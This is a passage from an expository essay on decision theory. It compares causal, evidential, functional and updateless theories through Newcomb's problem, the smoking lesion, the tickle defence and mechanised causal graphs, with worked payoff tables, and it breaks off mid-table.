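In Newcomb's problem, two dependency hypotheses are enough: that the box is full and that it is empty. Suppose a thousand people face the problem, and each person's makeup fully determines their choice. The predictor can err only because she cannot observe their makeup perfectly, a possibility that Schwarz describes.

| | Box is full | Box is empty |
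|---|---|---|
| One-boxing makeup, takes one box | 495 | 5 |
| Two-boxing makeup, takes both | 5 | 495 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

An agent that knows only that it is one of the thousand has a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis. Its calculation is

one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000

two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

and it takes both boxes. Nobody in this population intervenes. In both columns, every person chooses as they do because of their makeup, and the agent can know this about itself. It holds its credences in the two hypotheses fixed while it compares the acts, but it never supposes that its act is free of causes. Nor does it suppose that the act and the hypotheses are uncorrelated. Lewis wrote, in a passage Gallow quotes, that dependency hypotheses are independent of the act "in a causal sense, though not necessarily in the probabilistic sense".

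The smoking lesion problem works the same way. The agent holds fixed its credence that it has the lesion and gets the same values as it would with the cut, even though the lesion still causes people to smoke.

Lewis's formula requires the agent to have some credence in A and K together, because otherwise the probability of an outcome given A and K is undefined. If the predictor is infallible and the agent knows it, then "I take one box and it is empty" has a credence of zero, and the formula gives no value for one-boxing. Rabinowicz notes that Lewis therefore had to assume that agents are never absolutely certain that such a combination is false. Lewis defended the assumption by arguing that absolute certainty amounts to a resolution never to change one's mind, which he found objectionable. Gibbard and Harper's formula avoids this problem, as does the cut, provided that the modeller has specified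 what each act would pay with each content of the box.

### Supposing an act

James Joyce's 1999 version is more general. It uses a rule, called an *imaging function*, to spread each possible world's probability over worlds in which the agent performs the act. Adding the results gives a new probability distribution, which Joyce interprets as how likely each world would be if the agent performed the act. The act's utility is the average value of the worlds, weighted by that distribution.

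Lewis's theory is one way to specify the rule. In the table, when the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, the probability of the 495 people who take one full box moves to worlds where someone takes both and the box is still full. In this population, those worlds contain only people with a two-boxing makeup. So the supposition doesn't involve anyone acting against their makeup, unlike a calculation that deletes the arrow from makeup to choice.

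Joyce wanted generality partly because the chances in a counterfactual may be as unsettled as the outcome. If you had one more child than you ever will, she might become a dentist, but Joyce thought there was no answer to how likely that would be. He also proved a representation theorem, which derives probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. The theorem yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets its probabilities.

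Lewis thought that the versions of causal decision theory were more alike than they seem, and under fairly mild assumptions they do agree. Rabinowicz, who thought Lewis overstated the similarity, describes a case in which they disagree. An agent is certain that an act has an even chance of leading to some good outcome, but has a hunch that the outcome will occur if it acts. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 and the agent's credence that it will occur if the agent acts is 0.8. The act is then worth 80 on Lewis's formula, but 50 on Howard Sobel's version, which uses the chances themselves. Lewis considered cases of apparent foreknowledge more problematic for decision theory than Newcomb's problem, and had no firm view about them.

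### Are interventions redundant?

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, combines dependency hypotheses with interventions. Joyce had objected that Lewis's theory doesn't apply to the "small world" decisions people actually face, in which they consider only a few features of their situation. Stern's answer is to let causal models serve as the dependency hypotheses. As Schwarz writes it out, the formula is

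EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A) and K) V(O).

Stern keeps Lewis's unconditional Cr(K) because an agent that is unsure of the objective chances may find that even its interventions are correlated with things they don't cause. Meek and Glymour's proposal would let that correlation influence the choice.

Schwarz calls the result "doubly causal" and argues that a theory doesn't need both devices. Two causal models of Newcomb's problem can have the same graph but different probabilities, so that the predictor has certainly predicted one-boxing in one model and two-boxing in the other. Within either model the contents of the box are settled, so the act can't be evidence about them, and conditioning on taking one box gives the same result as conditioning on an intervention to take one box. If that is right, the theory can drop the do-operator, and what remains is essentially the theory of Lewis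 and Skyrms with causal models as its hypotheses.

The argument depends on how finely the agent divides its hypotheses. It could instead use a single causal model, containing the graph and frequencies of the whole population. Here are the values of one-boxing and two-boxing, in that order, for the thousand people above:

| Hypotheses | Conditioning on the act | Using do(act) |
|---|---|---|
| One model of the whole population | 990,000 and 11,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |
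| Two models, box full and box empty | 500,000 and 501,000 | 500,000 and 501,000 |

With a single model, conditioning on the act gives the evidential answer, and only the intervention prevents this. So interventions are redundant only once the hypotheses settle every factor that is correlated with the act, outside its influence, and important to the outcome. Schwarz argues that the hypotheses should settle the box's contents because, if probabilities in a causal model are objective chances, it is natural to think that the contents are no longer a matter of chance by the time of the decision. Someone who reads those probabilities as population frequencies can resist this argument, though Schwarz thinks that frequencies also cause trouble for interventionists, partly because they make suitable interventions harder to find.

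The agent can also divide its hypotheses too finely. If it added its makeup to the hypotheses for the thousand people, one of them would be "one-boxing makeup, full box". Nobody with that makeup takes both boxes, so two-boxing would have no defined value. The agent must include what its act is a sign of when that matters to the outcome, but leave out anything that fully determines the act. This is easy in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box matter and the makeup doesn't, but harder if the agent also cares what sort of person it is. Someone who deletes arrows doesn't face this particular problem and can leave the makeup in the model.

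### What the objections still reach

The version of causal decision theory that uses dependency hypotheses avoids the complaint that the theory must treat choices as uncaused. Schwarz makes that complaint against interventionists. He argues that if an agent's makeup fully determines its choice, no intervention on the choice is available, yet the agent still has a decision to make. He thinks this is clearest with robots, because almost nobody believes they have the strong kind of free will that determinism would rule out. Lewis's agent doesn't need that kind of free will, but it does need some uncertainty about what it will do and the ability to distinguish what depends on its act from what doesn't.

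But this version does not answer critics who think that an agent should take into account what its choice reveals. *Causal Decision Theory is false* opens with the charge that the theory "cares only about the effects of a contemplated act, not its causes", which applies to Lewis as much as to Pearl. Lewis would not have wanted to escape the charge, because he regarded the alternative as a way of managing the news. Stern likewise considers it a merit of Lewis's approach that correlations between an agent's act and things the act cannot cause are irrelevant to the choice.

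The dispute over evidence is therefore separate from the dispute over uncaused choice. Someone could abandon the cut, accept that an agent's makeup causes every decision, and still take both boxes. To refute that person, a one-boxer has to argue that Cr(K | A) is the right weight for a hypothesis the agent can't influence. Even a two-boxer has to decide which unconditional credence to use, since an agent's credence in K may change during deliberation as the agent notices which way it is leaning.

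## The view that a choice is evidence about the chooser

Evidential decision theorists think a hypothesis K should be weighted by Cr(K | A) even if the agent can't influence whether K is true. Their theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions that an agent can believe to some degree and learn to be true. As Lewis observed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Jeffrey defines expected utility in entirely non-causal terms, so an agent that uses his definition has no causal arrows to delete.

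Huw Price, starting with "Against Causal Decision Theory" (1986), and Arif Ahmed have both defended the evidential side at length. Ahmed opens the preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) by calling causality "a pointless superstition", but he argues only that it is pointless. He accepts that causal relations exist but denies that beliefs about them have any special role in decisions. According to Weirich's (2015) review of the book, Ahmed also favours evidential decision theory because it is simpler, since an agent can apply it without information about causes.

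Price and Liu ask whether it is rational to do A for the sake of B because A causes B, or whether A counts as a cause of B because it is rational to do A for the sake of B. Causal decision theorists seem to presuppose the first answer. Price also argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks the contents of the box depend evidentially on their choice must think they depend on it causally as well, regardless of the story's stipulations.

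Both authors have to answer the argument from dominance, that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The example of the student who decided not to study shows that dominance arguments need some restriction. Ahmed restricts them to states that are evidentially independent of the acts, and causalists to states that are causally independent of the acts. Only the causalists' restriction allows the argument in Newcomb's problem, so dominance can't settle the dispute.

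### No reason to think oneself an exception

Evidentialists object to the cut mainly because it makes the agent use the wrong numbers. For Newcomb's problem, the argument goes like this:

1. Of the people who take one box, 99 per cent find a million dollars in it.
2. The agent knows nothing that sets it apart from those people.
3. So it should be 99 per cent confident that the box is full if it takes only that box.
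4. A causal agent evaluates one-boxing with a different probability, the same one that it uses for two-boxing.
5. So its value for one-boxing is not what it should expect to get by one-boxing.

An agent that believes it is intervening has to reject the second step, which is why that belief seems unreasonable in Newcomb's problem. Lewis's agent is in a better position because it can accept every step, including the conclusion, and still deny that an act's value should be a forecast of what the agent will get.

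An agent that takes this line uses one probability to choose and another to predict. Ahmed's Newcomb-Insurance problem, which Weirich describes, brings the two together. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on the predictor. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs in dollars are:

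| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | 125 | −75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | 175 | −25 |

By the time of the bet, the agent's choice is in the past and counts as evidence, so a causal agent bets that the predictor was right. If it foresees this and thinks the predictor is less than 50 per cent likely to have predicted one-boxing, it first takes both boxes. It then gets $25 for certain, although one-boxing and betting against her would have given it $75 for certain. Causalists often complain that a one-boxer could have done better, and Ahmed argues that the same complaint now applies to them. Weirich replies that an agent directly controls only one choice at a time, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is.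 The evidential agent one-boxes and bets on the predictor, which is also $50 worse than another pair of choices whatever she predicted, but evidentialists never thought that this made a choice irrational.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers also appeal to the money itself. The argument takes its name from their taunt to two-boxers, who claim to be rational but end up poor. Ahmed and Price defended it in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps, which come to this:

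1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Therefore one-boxing is foreseeably the better option.
4. Therefore causal decision theory commits people to an option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed as saying elsewhere that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

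Causalists agree that one-boxers get richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Every one-boxer who left with a million could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Most two-boxers had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and they took the $1,000. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, compares this with Bluecomb, a problem in which an observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both, one-boxers will get richer, but only because of their eye color.

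The comparison is imperfect because people know their own eye colour. As Wells notes, taking one box therefore gives them no new evidence about its contents, so an evidential agent takes both. An agent in Newcomb's problem usually can't inspect its own makeup so easily. But Bluecomb shows that one group can be richer because of its opportunities rather than its choices. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that causalists should treat long-run wealth *creation*, not long-run wealth, as the sign of rationality.

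Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better given what is already in the box, but he says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causalists have only an intuition that it matters, and that the evidence against that intuition is overwhelming. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives another argument. In a Frankfurt case, someone would make an agent act in a certain way if the agent were going to do anything else, but never has to step in. Many philosophers say that such an agent had no opportunity to do otherwise, because the other person would have foreseen it and intervened. By that standard, a two-boxer did have an opportunity to get a million, because the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing and filled the box. Ahmed concludes that causalists who accept the usual view of Frankfurt cases can't defend two-boxing by appealing to opportunities. This argument doesn't affect causalists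 who don't accept that view.

There are also cases in which evidential agents end up poorer. In one by Weatherson, a demon predicts a player's strategy. The player then sees how a coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down", and the demon guesses the result of the toss. The player's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says Down | 0 | 0 |
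| Tails, says Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, says Down | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says Up on heads. On tails, an evidential agent expects 44 from saying Down and 34 from saying Up, because the demon will have foreseen either choice, and if it foresaw Up it must guess at random. The agent therefore says Down, which reveals the coin's result every time, and it averages 42. An agent that follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory always says Up, so the demon has to guess, and the agent averages 127.

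Weatherson doesn't think this refutes evidential decision theory. The causal agent is ahead because of the 400 payoff, which it can win only on heads, where the theories agree. If that payoff were below 60, the evidential agent would do better on average, although nothing relevant to the disputed choice would have changed. Average returns therefore seem a poor test of either theory.

Even in Newcomb's problem, it is unclear which averages to compare. Ahmed compares agents who have the same information when they choose, and finds that one-boxers do better. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, compares agents who face the same box contents, and finds that two-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that neither side can justify its comparison without begging the question. If that is right, the argument from averages adds little to the no-exception argument, because it only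 restates the conditional probabilities that causalists already refuse to use.

### The tickle defence

The smoking lesion is a harder case for evidentialists, because almost everyone thinks the agent should smoke. Many evidentialists answer that an evidential agent would smoke too, once it took account of everything it knew about itself. Ellery Eells developed this reply, now called the *tickle defence*, in 1982.

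The defence starts from the claim that the lesion most plausibly makes people smoke by giving them an urge they can feel. An agent that feels the urge already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. In the causal graph, the urge lies on the path from the lesion to smoking, so smoking and the lesion become independent once the agent knows whether it has the urge.

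Take the same thousand people as before. Suppose that all 200 people with the lesion feel the urge, along with 160 of the 800 people without it. Of those who feel it, 80 per cent smoke; of those who don't, 5 per cent do. The totals are the same as in the original example:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge and lesion | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Urge, no lesion | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| No urge, no lesion | 32 | 608 | 640 |
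| Everyone | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Among people with the urge, 160 of the 288 smokers have the lesion, and so do 40 of the 72 who abstain. Both fractions are five ninths. The probability of cancer is therefore 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.1, or about 0.544, whichever they do. For an agent that feels the urge, the evidential values are

smoke: 5 − 54.4 = −49.4

abstain: −54.4

and for an agent that doesn't feel it they are −5 and −10. In both cases the evidential agent smokes, without any cut. The risk that it uses is also the true rate among people who feel what it feels and do what it does, as the no-exception argument demands. A causal agent that had noticed the urge would use the same figure.

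A causalist such as Vassend sees this as another imitation of causal reasoning, with the urge as the confounder held fixed. An evidentialist can reply that the agent conditions on the urge simply because it has noticed the urge. The agent needs to know how often people with the urge have the lesion, but it doesn't need a causal graph.

The defence has the awkward consequence that it can lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of a thousand people lean towards one box and half towards both. The predictor detects everyone's leaning perfectly but doesn't foresee that five people in each group will switch at the last moment, so she is right about 99 per cent of them. Everyone who leans towards one box has a full box, including the five who switch. An evidential agent that knows it leans this way values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000,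 so it takes both. If it knows it leans the other way, the values are $0 and $1,000, and it still takes both.

Some evidentialists welcomed this. Wells lists Jeffrey, Eells and Price (in 1986) among those who tried to reconcile evidential decision theory with two-boxing, though Jeffrey used a different idea, *ratifiability*, in which the agent evaluates its options supposing that it has already decided. These writers can't also use the argument that one-boxers end up richer, since they recommend two-boxing, which leaves people poorer. Price had changed sides by 2012, when he and Ahmed defended that argument.

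### Where the defence fails

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists three assumptions behind Eells's defence. The first is that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation. The second is that the agent is sufficiently aware of all of these. The third is that if the agent sometimes fails to do what it has chosen, these failures are symmetric, so that they don't bring back a correlation between its acts and the states those acts can't affect.

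In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz doubts that rational agents must know their own desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that is best by its actual beliefs and desires, and an agent could do this reliably without knowing what they are. In the lesion case, if an agent can't detect its urge, the original values of −45 for smoking and −14.7 for abstaining apply again, so it abstains.

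Ahmed suggests that such an agent would discover its desire by deliberating, because it would become confident that it was going to smoke. Schwarz replies that this comes too late. If the agent is certain that it will smoke, it has already decided, and abstaining no longer has a defined evidential value. If it is less than certain, smoking is still bad news.

Ahmed also has an argument that doesn't depend on full self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is bad news about whether it has the gene, which plays the lesion's role in this version. Suppose it also knows that if it abstains, it will do so because smoking is bad news. Abstaining would then show only that the agent responds to bad news, not that it lacks the gene. But in that case smoking wasn't bad news about the gene after all.

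Schwarz answers with a more detailed story. The gene produces such a strong desire to smoke that people with the gene would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this. Since everyone with the gene smokes, abstaining would be excellent news by the agent's actual preferences, so by evidential decision theory it should abstain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because an agent that is unsure of its desires can't be sure that smoking is bad news. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, it seems to be a counterexample, however rare such agents are.

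Slips, in which an agent does the opposite of what he chose, cause trouble even for an agent with perfect self-knowledge. In Bas van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Armendt discusses, each of two prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. The prisoners reason alike. Suppose they both choose to inform, but slip in a tenth of cases, always together. A prisoner who knows all his beliefs and desires, and what he has chosen, still can't tell whether he will slip. His silence would be evidence of the other's silence, so evidential decision theory favours silence.

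Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that standards of rational choice don't apply to the extent that slips enforce a correlation like this. Armendt thinks they apply as long as deliberation makes some difference to what the agent does. Ahmed has a better answer for a similar version of the lesion case, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke succeeds. He says the agent's real option is to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene.

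That answer doesn't help against the predictor Stern describes, who considers both the subject's inclination and whether they will follow through on it. If she is right 99 per cent of the time both among subjects who lean towards one-boxing and among those who lean towards two-boxing, the expected values for an agent that knows its leaning are still $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Stern says that philosophers now widely accept that some cases of this kind defeat the defence.

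### Smoking and taking one box

Some critics of the cut want to smoke in the lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem. If self-knowledge makes the act uninformative in both problems, an evidential agent smokes and takes both boxes, and if it does so in neither, the agent abstains and takes one box. To defend the popular combination of smoking and taking one box, these critics therefore have to find a difference that is missing from the causal graph the two problems share.

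The difference between the medical cases and those with a predictor may lie in what the agent can know about itself. Once an agent notices an urge, its choice may tell it nothing more about the urge's cause, but if a predictor tracks the choice itself, the choice remains informative whatever the agent notices. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* explains the difference in terms of reasons. Abstaining because one can't stand tobacco is evidence against having the lesion, but abstaining to avoid cancer is not. Someone playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves can expect the copy to choose as they do, whatever their reasons. Ahmed similarly rejects most supposedly realistic Newcomb problems, including the medical ones, and accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where evidential decision theory recommends cooperation.

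This gives the popular answers without cutting the choice off from its causes, but only if certain facts about the agent's psychology hold. If the lesion acted on the last step before smoking, as Stern's predictor does on the last step before choosing, the evidential agent would abstain. Someone who thinks smoking is obviously right in the lesion case probably doesn't think so because the urge is easy to notice.

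*Egan and Agents* proposes changing the formula instead. If a test shows that the evidential rule would mislead the agent, the agent replaces its conditional credences with fictive ones set to equal values. But the agent is then again choosing with probabilities it doesn't believe, which was the original objection to the cut.

The remaining option is to accept both evidential verdicts. *Did EDT get it right all along?* accepts them, arguing that abstaining is correct in medical Newcomb problems. This position is at least consistent, and the no-exception argument supports it if the agent knows only the original frequencies. But it requires the agent to give up a harmless pleasure for no gain in health.

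## The view that the cut belongs at the decision procedure

Another group of critics keeps the method of deleting arrows but thinks causal decision theorists delete the wrong ones. They think an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure reached a different conclusion, rather than what would happen if it performed a different act. Eliezer Yudkowsky called his version *timeless decision theory*. He and Nate Soares later proposed *functional decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They claim an agent following this theory will smoke in the lesion case and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

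### A right verdict from a wrong number

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, objects to the causal calculation even in the lesion case, where he agrees that the agent should smoke. The causal agent evaluates smoking with a cancer risk of 0.26, although the rate among smokers is 0.50. The error does no harm there because it affects both options equally. In Newcomb's problem, the same error costs the agent a million dollars, because the agent expects the box to be full at the base rate whichever option it considers.

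So far this is the evidentialist's complaint, and one might expect Yudkowsky to give up the cut. He keeps one because of an example from Gary Drescher, to whom he was replying. Suppose an agent can take any of several actions, where A6 is worth 6 and A7 is worth 7. It knows that it always takes the most valuable action available. It evaluates A7 correctly, then turns to A6 and reasons like this:

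1. Suppose I take A6.
2. I always take the most valuable action.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. So A6 must be worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. The inference is sound, and it leads to a contradiction because the agent has supposed something that its other knowledge rules out. So the agent has to set aside some of what it knows while it considers A6. Yudkowsky proposes severing the result of the agent's calculation from whatever leads to it, so that the agent can suppose A6 without inferring anything about why it would have chosen it. He suggests that the calculation might otherwise never end, since the agent would have to model its own output to produce it.

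An agent that is uncertain about what it will do avoids the contradiction but can still choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. The agent is nearly certain that it will take the $1, and that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck its brain, in which case it would need a $1,000 check-up. An evidential agent therefore values the $100 at −$900 and takes the $1, which confirms its expectation.

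These examples give us good reason to block some inferences from an act to its causes, but they don't show where the cut should go. An agent that deletes the arrows into its physical act also avoids Drescher's contradiction and takes the $100.

### The calculators on Mars and Venus

Yudkowsky's argument for moving the cut starts with an example in which a factory on Earth puts copies of a letter into two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. The envelopes' contents are correlated only for someone who hasn't read the letter, because the letter is their common cause and knowing what it says screens them off from each other.

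Now suppose the factory makes two calculators, both set to work out 123 × 456. An engineer inspects every part of both before they leave, but she hasn't done the multiplication. She knows everything about their shared physical origin, yet her expectations about the two screens are still correlated. When she hears that the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, she will expect the same number on Mars.

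The causal Markov condition rules out this correlation, because neither calculator affects the other and the engineer has observed all their common physical causes. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph is missing a node for the result of 123 × 456, about which she was uncertain, with an arrow to each screen. He applies the same argument to an agent and a predictor. The agent may have read its own program and may know that the predictor has a copy, without yet knowing what it will decide. Its act and the contents of the box are then still correlated, given everything physical that it has observed. Here the missing node is the output of the agent's decision calculation. He invites readers to find another causal graph that fits the same facts.

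Yudkowsky's reading of the probabilities in a causal graph is reasonable in a theory of choice, because an agent has to choose with whatever uncertainty it has, including uncertainty about arithmetic. If the probabilities were physical chances instead, the original graph would be fine, because both screens are certain to show 56,088 and certainties aren't correlated.

A more serious gap is that the argument only adds a node. A causal decision theorist could accept the larger graph, delete the arrow from the new node to the act, and take both boxes as before. The agent will one-box only if it also regards the output of the calculation, rather than the movement of its hand, as what it is choosing.

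### Setting the output

Yudkowsky and Soares replace do(act = a) in the causal rule with do(F = a), where F is the output of the agent's decision function for its present beliefs and observations. The intervention now cuts the arrows into F and leaves the arrows out of F in place.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to both the act and the prediction, because the predictor uses an accurate model of the agent's decision function. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same as for an evidential agent. The functional agent believes that the act and the prediction both depend on F, not that its act sends a signal into the past.

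The agent can also foresee that it will take one box, so it is almost sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, because it would take both boxes only if its function returned a different output, and then the predictor would probably have left the box empty. They think that varying the act while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. They reject the argument from dominance because it compares acts in this way.

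The link between act and prediction is still partly physical, since the predictor must have learned about the agent somehow. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss a case that depends on logic alone. Two identical deterministic programs play a prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that the other is identical. The payoffs to each program are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
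|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other program cooperates, a causal agent values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defection is worth more whatever *p* is, so the agent and its copy both defect and each gets 1. An agent that sets the output of the algorithm they share compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates, even though it doesn't care about the other program's payoff. Soares and Fallenstein attribute this kind of reasoning to Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, a close relative of functional decision theory.

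Cooperation can be better even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. With these payoffs, cooperation is better as long as the players' choices match more than 75 per cent of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein grant that the causal calculation is correct if a programmer can alter one of the programs between the copying and the game. In that case, she should make it defect. But if she is writing the code that both programs will run, she should make it cooperate. The causal agent reasons as if someone were altering only its own program.

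A causal agent that expected to be copied would partly agree with this view. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause its copy to cooperate as well. After the copying, it would see no reason to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent that revised its decision theory at 7 a.m. would adopt the timeless rule for anything its program physically influenced after 7 a.m. and keep the causal rule for everything earlier. He and Soares think a correct theory should recommend its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational.

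### Why the agent still smokes

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, looks for a difference between the medical cases and Newcomb's problem that even a causal agent would recognise. His medical case concerns a gene that makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, against which gum gives some protection. The death rates are:

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
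|---|---|---|
| Have the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Do not have it | 8% | 11% |

A causal agent that could bind itself before the predictor examined it would bind itself to taking one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to fill that box. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoiding gum, since no resolution can change its genes. Yudkowsky takes this as preliminary evidence that the two problems differ in structure. A two-boxer can reply that it only shows a difference between acting before the prediction and acting after it.

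In functional decision theory, the agent's decision function, F, influences the prediction because the predictor reasons about F, but it doesn't influence cancer because the lesion doesn't reason about anything. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. An agent with the lesion runs a decision function that values smoking at 1,000, and an agent without it runs one that slightly dislikes smoking. The agent can't tell which function it is running. The probability of the lesion stays at *p* whether the agent sets the first function's output to "smoke" or "refrain". Smoking is then better by 1,000*p*, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that the first function is in control.

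This gives the verdict that most people want, but it seems to repeat the mistake that Yudkowsky found in the causal calculation. If everyone in the model follows the theory, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, so a smoker certainly has the lesion. The functional agent still evaluates smoking with *p*. Yudkowsky's earlier version avoided this by assuming that the agent could inspect its own utility function. As in the tickle defence, an agent that saw a positive value for smoking would already know that it had the gene, and would use the right probability throughout. The later agent lacks this self-knowledge, so it reaches the right verdict using a probability that is wrong in the same way as the causal calculation's.

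Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the scenarios an agent constructs to compare options aren't beliefs. They describe these scenarios as tools, like notes on scratch paper. But a causal agent can say the same about its 0.26, so they would have to drop the original charge.

They give little weight to the lesion case, which they call "badly confused", because in a population of evidential agents nobody would smoke, and the correlation that leads an evidential agent not to smoke wouldn't exist. They prefer the termite letter as a test. A functional agent that receives the letter refuses to pay, because the output of its function affects whether such a letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

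### Spohn's decision before the decision

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also moves back from the act to something that produces it, but he chooses a state of mind rather than the output of a mathematical function. He had defended two-boxing since 1976, with a theory he describes as very close to Meek and Glymour's. He came to think that the usual graph of Newcomb's problem omits an important variable, the decision situation, which is his term for the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. A *reflexive decision graph* includes this variable as a cause of the act.

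He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the money depends only on the scan. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this now, it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

Spohn draws two graphs. In the first, you decide at noon. Your decision causes you to drink or not but doesn't affect the scan, so you should decide not to drink. In the second, you decide before midnight, and your decision causes both the scan result and what you do at noon. Deciding to drink is then worth the illness, and at noon you carry out that decision. Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided.

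Newcomb's problem also has two graphs. Ellery Eells posited an unknown common cause of the prediction and the agent's decision situation. The tickle defence then leads an agent that knows its decision situation to take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the decision situation is itself the common cause of the prediction and the act. If the decision influences the prediction, then by ordinary causal reasoning the agent should decide to take one box. In a graph that leaves the decision out, this influence appears only as an arrow from the act back to the prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow" because it is left over from the common cause and does not represent backwards causation.

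He still counts himself a causal decision theorist because every arrow in the reflexive graph is an ordinary causal one. If a gene caused both smoking and cancer, he wouldn't tell someone who had it to abstain, but he would if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some separate route. The harm would then come from the desire that leads to the act, and a rational person would avoid having that desire at all.

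The difficulty is that the scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem usually hears about the boxes after the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as most people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He allows that this may be the weak part of his account. The point matters because an agent who does reopen the question in front of the boxes is in the position of someone deciding at noon whether to drink the toxin, and according to Spohn's own first graph, that person should not drink.

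### Which arrow each theory cuts

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares these proposals using graphs. In a *mechanised* graph, each variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has an arrow to the decision. It also has an arrow to the prediction's mechanism, because an accurate predictor responds to the agent's policy.

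The three theories perform different operations on this one graph:

- An evidential agent cuts nothing. It conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the policy and so about the prediction.
- A causal agent intervenes on the decision. This cuts the arrow from policy to decision, and the decision is then no evidence about the prediction.
- A functional agent intervenes on the policy. The arrows from the policy to the decision and to the prediction both survive, so the agent takes one box in order to affect the box's contents.

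A second difference appears when the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Causal and evidential agents both take the extra $1,000 even when they see the million. The predictor usually foresees this, so they usually find the second box empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, these agents average 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. An agent that would take only the second box on seeing it full, but both boxes on seeing it empty, averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

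To reach the second policy, an agent must choose among policies and also refrain from conditioning on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination *updateless*. It is independent of whether the agent conditions or intervenes, and of whether the arrows in its graph are physical or logical, which gives six theories:

| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
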